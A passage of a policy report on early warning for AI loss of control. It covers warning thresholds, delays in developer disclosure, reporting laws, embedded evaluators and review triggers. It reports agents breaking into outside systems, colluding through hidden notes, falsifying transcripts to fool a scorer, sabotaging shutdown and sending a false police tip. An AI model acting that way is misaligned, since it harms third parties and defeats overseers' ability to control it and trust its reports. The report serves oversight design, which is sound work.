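The institute believes that all seven indicators have already appeared, so analysts can learn nothing more from seeing one for the first time. It therefore uses warning levels based on where the behaviors appear, how often, and in what combinations. The approach is sensible, but the thresholds are too low. Level 2 requires only an isolated production incident or several research findings on one indicator, and the February paper described both. By the institute's own criteria, the world had reached at least Level 2 five months before the break-in. The institute still rated it at Level 2 afterwards, so an official relying on the level alone would have seen no reason to do anything differently.

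Some definitions are also too broad. The institute counts insecure code as goal misgeneralization, citing research that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so this sign should barely change an analyst's estimate.

Tracking how often models resist shutdown would be more useful than recording when one first does. o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, and testers can compare that rate with the next model's if they keep the instructions the same. The wording matters because clearer orders to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage in some models, though they did not eliminate it. A unit could announce in advance that it will start a review if any widely used model resists a clearly worded shutdown order in more than, say, 1 percent of trials. The right threshold is debatable, but setting one would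 let people tell when a model had crossed it.

### Warning ahead or recording harm

Levels 2 to 4 depend heavily on production incidents, so the rating tends to rise after something has gone wrong. The institute partly concedes this, saying that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in wide use and may act too quickly for people to contain them. It therefore recommends monitoring models continuously after release.

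Incident counts can also lag behind events because companies don't always notice what their models have done. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. The earliest dated from April, so a count of known incidents in May would have missed it.

OpenAI's agents left their first note 60 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Most of what they did in between happened in training or tests and would have counted as Level 1, the same level as any laboratory demonstration of shutdown resistance. The levels therefore gave no special weight to the most alarming change, that supposedly isolated agents had begun to help one another. Some agents also reached outside systems before the main attack. In May, a few used strangers' Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the internet. On 9 July, one broke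 into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and agents also began using a stranger's account on another platform.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." That is a guess, but a good argument against any scheme that requires several more incidents before moving to a higher level.

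### What "scheming" assumes

The Institute for Security and Technology says that "scheming" does not require malicious intent, despite what the word suggests. A model can learn to hide things simply because training rewarded the results. But the definition still refers to the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals," and analysts can rarely observe a goal directly.

Accounts of the July agents show how difficult this is. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking," and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group, though a few refused. The later account is more convincing because it draws on the agents' written reasoning, although the institute warns that such writing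 does not always reflect a model's real reasoning. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to cause damage for its own sake.

The institute's definition of deception has a related problem, since it requires false beliefs in humans. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that tampered with transcripts always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. A strict reader could therefore argue that there was no deception, even though the same tampering could have misled a human investigator. Analysts could avoid much of this argument by recording actions, such as "falsified a log" or "used an account without permission," and discussing motives separately.

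Some critics object to the idea of AI getting out of control. An article in The National Interest (2026) points out that people lowered the safety limits, designed the sandbox and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet, and that all of these decisions were "reviewable and preventable." OpenAI's later experiments support the point, since the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a human mistake can still lead to loss of control, as it can in an aircraft. The criticism is most useful for identifying decisions that a warning unit can check before an agent does anything wrong.

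### Earlier signs to add

The history of the break-in suggests several signs that the seven indicators miss or describe too loosely.

| Sign | What happened before the break-in | What a unit should track |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and did not monitor the agents' reasoning | Which tests of powerful models lack these protections |
| Greater persistence | Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up | How often each model stops when a task is impossible |
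| Worsening conduct in training | Agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one training run went on | The rate for each run, measured the same way each time |
| Unapproved contact | Agents left notes for one another from May | Any communication between agents that should be working alone |
| Near misses | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue | Each serious alert, what staff decided and why |

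Weak controls could be the earliest warning sign. The Institute for Security and Technology found that all the summer's incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. If a unit knew that a company was about to test a highly persistent model under these conditions, it could raise the matter before the test began.

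Trends in training could have given OpenAI weeks of notice. After the break-in, it reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model, using monitors it had improved by studying what went wrong. It found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had both increased as training continued. Analysts should now start collecting comparable figures for runs that led to no incident. Nobody has published any, so analysts can't yet say how often such an increase is a false alarm.

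Real-time monitoring would have given much less warning time. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is long enough to stop a test but not to change a policy.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. A better indicator list helps staff notice signs they would otherwise miss. To address the failure to act, OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to the June alert, it might have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

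The institute promised in February to keep monitoring for loss of control, and its August follow-up was a useful start. In it, the institute asked what instructions the agents had received, who else they had affected, and whether similar incidents at two companies meant that models had crossed a common threshold of ability. The reports of 26 August provided some of the answers, but the institute does not appear to have published a new rating since then.

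## Getting information from AI developers

Analysts can use an indicator only if someone can see whether it has appeared, and in frontier AI that person usually works for the developer. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026 were on the company's systems for two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Even with good indicator lists, a warning unit that can't get such information quickly will mostly explain incidents after they happen.

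### How late the 2026 disclosures came

The table lists incidents, nearly all from 2026, in which AI models did something their testers had not authorized. The delay is the time from the event to the first known notice outside the organization running the test.

| Incident | Date of event | Discovery | First known notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic test model submits 19 visa applications to the State Department | August 2025 (year uncertain) | Late September 2026 | Anthropic told the department on 8 October | More than 13 months |
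| Another visa application | May | Late September | Anthropic told the department on 8 October | Four to five months |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations during tests | From April | July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Breach in a Google test | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it about 19 September | About four months |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
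| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |
| Models exceed the scope of a UK AISI cyber test | Test began 25 July | By 3 August | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | Up to 9 days |

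The length of the delay depends on the year of the 19 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in August 2025, while UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* gives only the month. If they date from August 2026, the delay was five to ten weeks. The discovery date comes from TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, and the dates of the British test come from OpenAI.

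A company can take much longer to discover an incident than to report it. During a test, a Claude model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting and submitted it as a tip, but a spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to find out and 9 more to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened that 81-day delay by only six days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check its records sooner. A unit should therefore ask each company how soon after a test someone reviews the records of what the model did, and how many of them they review.

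Hugging Face disclosed its break-in quickly because it was the victim and had noticed the break-in. Developers often took weeks or months to disclose later breakouts, in some cases doing so only after independent researchers had found them, according to a 12 November Reuters report published by CNA as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Other incidents may still be undiscovered.

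### What companies volunteer

The June 2026 executive order provides for 30 days of voluntary government access to a model before its release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is long enough to run tests and perhaps to warn the operators of a power grid. But a developer's own staff may have been using the model for months by then. A model the developer never plans to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, might not reach government testers at all.

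Officials also have little control over the timetable. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how federal agencies scrambled to get access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it in April. Britain's AISI had a different difficulty with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

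### What the law requires

The US government once had the legal power to get information earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

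State and European laws now impose most of the duties.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must provide | Deadline | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| The same law | Those developers with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | 1 January 2026 |
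| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent compliance audits, with published summaries | No incident deadline in the audit duty | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice that a model has passed or will pass the threshold; reports of serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice; "without undue delay" for incidents | 2 August 2025 |

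California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it against its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify on this ground, since the agents falsified records in a test of something else, but a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't. The false tip and the visa forms almost certainly fall outside the law.

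The quarterly summaries are more useful for warning because they cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, so a federal unit would need an arrangement with that office. The unit should also have a fallback, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers harmful.

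The EU's advance notice can arrive before a company has finished training a model, but so many models now pass 10^25 operations that the notice is little evidence of danger. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. It is unclear how far these duties, like those in the AI Act itself, apply to models still in testing.

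The Illinois audits described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) could show whether a company follows its own monitoring rules, which would help a warning unit judge how much to trust a company that reports no incidents. Audits are too slow to warn anyone of an incident in the week it happens.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see a worrying result within days. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

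Anthropic began by giving access to METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

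These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

OpenAI's own programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports, but it can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey.

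The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these short projects are much less than Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, nobody had a good answer.

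The criticism seems right if the purpose is warning. An evaluator with a fixed scope can answer an agreed question thoroughly, but a warning unit also needs someone who might overhear that a test has gone wrong. Both companies also choose their evaluators, so either could stop inviting an unwelcome one. Evaluators publish their findings, which takes time. A government should ask for a further term allowing evaluators to call the warning officer the same day they find a serious danger, without waiting for a report or a decision on redactions.

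### Employees and public sources

A whistleblower may be the only source if managers decide to hide something. California's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Other employees who find the same evidence lack this protection, though the state's general whistleblower law may cover them if the company has broken a law. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers throughout the United States.

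Legal protection may not reassure people who have seen colleagues lose their jobs. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside report about Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees some reason to keep quiet.

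A tip from one employee is also hard to check, because that person sees only part of the company and asking the company about the tip can reveal who sent it. The unit could reduce this risk by asking every frontier developer the same question at once.

Public sources are usually the slowest, but companies have the least control over them. Hugging Face's disclosure reached the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Users' complaints, outage notices and researchers' findings can also alert the unit to incidents. The unit can use these sources to check what developers report privately. If researchers uncover an incident that a developer should have reported and didn't, the unit learns that the developer's reports are incomplete.

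### What intelligence agencies may collect

American intelligence agencies can't fill these gaps by spying on American developers. Executive Order 12333 lets them gather foreign intelligence inside the country under certain conditions, but not to learn about the domestic activities of most American companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows collection from foreigners abroad with the help of US communications firms, forbids targeting Americans or anyone in the United States. To wiretap a company's engineer for intelligence purposes, the government would normally have to persuade a court that the engineer was probably an agent of a foreign power, and an unusual test result would be far from enough evidence of that.

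The agencies may accept information that a company volunteers. They may also use what they lawfully learn from foreign targets, such as a plan to steal a model's weights. They can therefore help most with theft, and much less with an American model that has become dangerous without foreign involvement.

Companies also face legal limits on what they can share. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. How far this covers conversations with an AI system is less settled. Reports of what a model did in the company's own tests mostly avoid the problem.

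### The Force's reporting protocol

The Super Intelligence Force issued a statement to the industry on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. It required companies to disclose incidents promptly and repair the harm, and called the process "not optional." However, it set no penalty for ignoring the requirement and no way to check compliance.

At its first official meeting six days later, the Force promised to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues," according to the White House account that NDTV published. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.) Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules.

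"Early warnings" may overstate how early these reports come, since companies report breaches and hacks only after they happen. A new jailbreak gives more notice because someone may report it before anyone does damage with it. The Force did not name earlier signs, such as a sudden gain in ability, a test with weak safeguards or an alert that staff decided to ignore. "Other issues" could cover all of these, but a company would need to be told so in writing.

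Reuters reported that at the 12 November meeting Emil Michael, who is responsible for the protocol, described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Published accounts disagree about who would get legal relief. Bloomberg, as relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, reported that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed, which is closer to the Reuters account. The difference matters because a developer whose AI agent breaks into a bank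 may have been careless, while the bank may have done nothing wrong. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, so relief for developers would also be a sharp change in policy.

The administration had announced no mandatory reporting by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. On 3 December the White House set dates for other parts of the accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA mentions no reporting protocol in its summary of the White House statement. Seven weeks after promising the protocol, the Force does not appear to have published a form, a deadline or an address for reports.

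### Two designs from 2024

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities before an incident occurs. These are capabilities that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software. The proposal resembles the practice of security researchers, who normally tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it.

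The process has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability. The finder sends it to a coordinator, a clearinghouse that accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports. The coordinator decides which reports deserve attention and passes them to defenders, the agencies and companies that can investigate further and prepare.

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can take over the controllers in water treatment plants. The coordinator might ask government evaluators to repeat the test, then give the result to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could help water companies protect their equipment. The coordinator could also ask other developers to check their own models. If this happens before release, defenders gain the time that a strategic warning should provide.

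The comparison with software is imperfect because a software maker can usually fix a flaw, while there may be no fix for a new AI capability. A detailed report could also show attackers what to try, so the coordinator would have to tell most defenders less than it knows.

The United States has since built part of this system. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency run together. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to those who can fix them. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle has a coordinator and defenders, but it handles only the flaws themselves. News that a model has become much better at finding flaws would have to come through another channel. The government's civilian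 testers can learn of such a change from the models they receive, but no federal office seems to be responsible for accepting capability reports from every kind of finder and sending them on.

The other design starts from emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, examines whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three of them: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

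Each scenario requires different detection measures. To detect an escape early, somebody has to review records of how the company uses and tests its models internally. Evidence of theft comes from the company's network security and from foreign intelligence. For biological misuse, the best sources are probably the company's monitoring of its users and reports of new jailbreaks.

Government measures meet some of these needs better than others. The Force's planned reports of hacks and jailbreaks would help with theft and misuse, and intelligence agencies already look for foreign hackers. The embedded evaluators are best placed to notice an escape, but they work inside the companies under private agreements. The federal government still has no regular source of its own there for information about escapes, the danger that caused most of the year's incidents.

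### The companies' objections

Companies fear that outsiders will expose their trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. The worry is legitimate, since details of how a model was trained can be both valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging the risk. But it applies mainly to publication, because a warning officer can read the full evidence in private. California already exempts the reports it receives from public records requests. Secrecy can also protect the tester, as in a pilot described by MINT Research in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts.

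A leak from the government is harder to rule out, especially after the breach of a system used by the CIA. The unit could send an analyst to read the most sensitive records at the company and take away only a written judgment. This would slow down a long investigation, but the government would hold fewer secrets for hackers to steal.

Companies worry about liability because a report of a mistake could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about digital threats. IBTimes UK noted in November that the law was due to lapse in early December. Even if renewed, it might not help much, because Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems and it may not cover a report that a company's own model deceived its testers.

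American aviation offers a better precedent. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not covered. A similar rule for AI could bar regulators from using a report against a company that filed it promptly, but let them act on other evidence. A company that reported late or hid what it knew would lose the protection. Such a rule would probably encourage earlier reporting than a general 12-month pause in enforcement, which would also protect companies that reported late.

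Overload is a practical problem for both sides. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic says Mythos found 6,202 serious flaws in open source software in about two months. A unit of 10 or 25 people could not read reports on that scale. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, wants cyber reporting rules to cover only verified, significant incidents and to give companies 72 hours to report an incident after confirming it, according to SC Media's *Tech industry pushes White House to use AI cyber defenses*. These limits would reduce paperwork but exclude most early signs, because a company can take weeks to confirm what they mean.

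Tiered thresholds would be a better compromise. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| What the company has noticed | When it reports | How much it must send |
|---|---|---|
| A model may have reached an outside system without permission, or someone may have stolen weights | The same day, even if unconfirmed | A phone call, with details later |
| A serious alert or a near miss | Within 72 hours of the alert | Half a page on what happened and what staff decided |
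| A large gain in a dangerous capability | Within a week of the result, and before wider internal use | The test result and its known weaknesses |
| A planned test of a powerful model with weak safeguards | Before it starts | The safeguards that are off and who is monitoring |
| Minor violations that existing controls stopped | Monthly | Counts, with the number of test runs |

Companies should be able to withdraw a mistaken report without penalty. Otherwise, their lawyers will insist on confirming everything before reporting it. Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported its 27 June alert by the end of June, 11 days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone outside the company could then have asked why agents that should have been working alone were using a message board.

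## Writing warnings and tying them to decisions

When a report such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 reaches the unit, analysts have to turn it into something an official can act on. Most reports won't deserve a minister's attention, so analysts need different documents for different readers, and an agreement about what each reader must do after opening one.

### The four products

The lengths below are suggestions.

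| Product | Main readers | Length | When | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily log | The unit's analysts and the duty desk | One or two lines per item | Every day | Who checked each report and what they decided, including reports nobody could explain |
| Indicator report | Evaluators and the officials who handle AI, cyber defense and biosecurity | Two pages | Monthly | The latest reading of every indicator, with its date |
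| Scenario review | Senior advisers and the ministers who would pay for preparations | Ten pages and a one-page summary | Quarterly | The odds of each scenario, any dissent, and indicators to add or retire |
| Urgent notice | The head of government and the official who can order a response | Half a page | When needed | One danger and the decision it requires |

Every product should state the judgment, its probability, what has changed, what would change the judgment again, and how much time is left to act. A phrase for each is enough in the log.

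The probability should be a number with a date attached. In 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

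Analysts have to calculate the time left to act. Suppose a danger requires a model that can complete tasks five times as long as today's best model can. That is about 2.3 doublings, which would take roughly nine months if task length doubles every four months and 16 months if it doubles every seven. If hospitals and power companies need six months to prepare, the government has three months to decide in the first case and ten in the second. The warning should give the three months, because an official who reads "nine months" may think it is safe to wait.

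An urgent notice about the June alert, written on 30 June, might have read as follows. The odds are invented.

> An AI company's agents are supposed to be working alone on a hacking test, but they are exchanging messages on a board they set up themselves. The company found the board on 27 June and let the test continue. We estimate a 15 percent chance that the agents will break into an outside company's systems by the end of July. We would lower this to about 2 percent given proof that they cannot reach the internet, and raise it above 50 percent if they made any contact with an outside server. The company can stop the test today, but within days stopping it may no longer help. A decision is needed by 6 p.m. on whether to ask the company to stop the test.

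### How often to report

In her Oman Observer article, Easterly wrote that her agency's earlier work with companies had lacked "cadence and consequence." She wants weekly assessments. The right interval depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how much longer the tasks that the best models can complete would get between reports, at METR's long-run rate and at the faster rate AISI found in more recent data (a doubling time rounded to four months).

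| Time since the last figures | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One quarter | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |

The bottom row shows an annual assessment that took three months to write, on the day before it is replaced. At the faster rate, its readers would be relying on a figure 13 times too low. Sarma and colleagues, who consider annual assessments too slow, cite the seven-month rate. Even at that rate, task length more than triples in a year, so their argument doesn't depend on the newer, less certain estimate.

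But readers don't always learn more from more frequent reports. A month's growth at the faster rate is about as large as the correction METR made to some of its estimates in March, so a single month's change could easily be measurement error. Analysts can list the readings monthly and usually wait for the quarterly review before revising the odds in response to a trend. A week's progress is too small to measure, so a weekly meeting is useful mainly for discussing incidents.

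Some reports should be due when specific events occur instead of on fixed dates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run its own project to build AGI. It proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as added computing power. A warning unit could ask private companies for the same three kinds of report.

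The schedule would also have to change if progress accelerated sharply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation of AI research. A quarterly review would then have to cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The calculation assumes that no shortage of computing power or other bottleneck slows progress, and the evidence on that is mixed. The unit can prepare with little effort by agreeing now to halve its reporting intervals if the measured doubling time halves.

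### Most early alarms will be false

Serious dangers are rare in any one quarter, so even a good alarm will usually be wrong when it sounds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a particular event has a 2 percent chance of happening each quarter. The unit's alarm catches 80 percent of real cases, but it also sounds in 10 percent of the quarters when nothing is coming.

In 20 of 1,000 such quarters, the event would be coming, and the alarm would sound in 16 of those 20. It would also sound in 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, would be right.

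Now suppose that analysts run a second check, just as accurate as the first, each time the alarm sounds.

| What has sounded | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both checks, if independent | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Both checks, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 12.8 | 49 | 21% |

A second, independent check raises the figure to 57 percent, but it has to rest on different evidence. If evaluators think a model is trying to get onto the internet, the company's network records would be a reasonable second check, whereas another team reading the same transcript could easily misunderstand the same passage.

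Requiring confirmation also means missing more real cases, because the two checks together catch 64 percent of them instead of 80. If the second check finds nothing, the chance of the event is still about 3.5 percent, higher than before the first alarm, so analysts should keep the case open for a while.

A unit watching ten such dangers would get slightly more than one unconfirmed alarm per quarter, and nearly all would be false. If it sent each one to the President, he would probably stop reading them within a year or two. Confirmed alarms would come a little less than once a year, which is rare enough that the unit could reasonably ask a busy leader to consider each one.

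The odds also affect how much a response should cost. If a precaution would fully prevent a harm that has a 14 percent chance of happening, it is worth taking when the harm would cost at least about seven times as much as the precaution. At 57 percent, the harm only needs to cost about 1.8 times as much. Officials can therefore respond to a first alarm by asking questions and repeating tests, and save most costly measures until an alarm is confirmed. The risk of a catastrophe could justify an expensive precaution before then.

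### Should a trigger act by itself?

People who want to decide in advance how to respond to warnings worry that leaders will otherwise delay. Pausing a model costs its developer money immediately, while the danger remains uncertain, so someone can always ask for another test before acting.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability. His main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could offer it only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting that help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or even keep the model.

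Karnofsky helped develop the idea, so he is an interested party, but he makes a good political argument for it. People who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever appear can sign the same commitment. The doubters would expect it to require little of them beyond the testing. The commitment also gives developers a reason to start on the protections early. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the related point that such commitments settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears.

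Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, are wary of treating indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In their view, people struggle to choose thresholds in advance and then argue about what it means when a model crosses one. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

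*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history. It describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people. Models have since done such things, so the post argues that companies should pause now, as if they had made those promises.

The history is weak evidence for either reading. Governments hadn't agreed on responses to those milestones, so their inaction doesn't show how a binding trigger would work. But many of the milestones passed without a disaster. Stopping all AI development when a model first passed a bar exam would have been a very expensive response to a false alarm, and would have discredited later triggers.

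Companies' own policies provide some experience with triggers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. An automatic rule therefore has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold.

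Competition is harder to plan for. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) says the leading companies have firmly committed to withholding models that lack the required safeguards, but notes that Anthropic's approach allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them. A commitment that one company makes alone will probably weaken when it becomes hard to keep. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, another LessWrong post, recommends that governments sign such commitments together, though each would then need to verify that the others were complying.

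The best compromise is a trigger that forces a review with a deadline. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment. A review could still drag on, so the rules should also specify what happens if nobody decides in time. For example, if agents in a test made unauthorized contact with an outside server, a named official would have 24 hours to decide whether the test could continue. If the official missed the deadline, the company would suspend that test for a week. Leaders could still overrule the analysts, but would have to do so in writing.

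Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an even faster procedure for a government AGI project. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, much as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges the risk of sabotage, which the approval requirement would limit. A private company could adopt this rule for its own staff, but a warning unit would need a law or a contract to impose it.

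She also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for pausing work. Officials would then hear about a problem while they still had several options. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other experts, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary and recommends that policymakers be able to replace them. The quarterly scenario review is a good time to do that, but nobody should be allowed to loosen a trigger while a review it started is still under way.

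### What each warning could start

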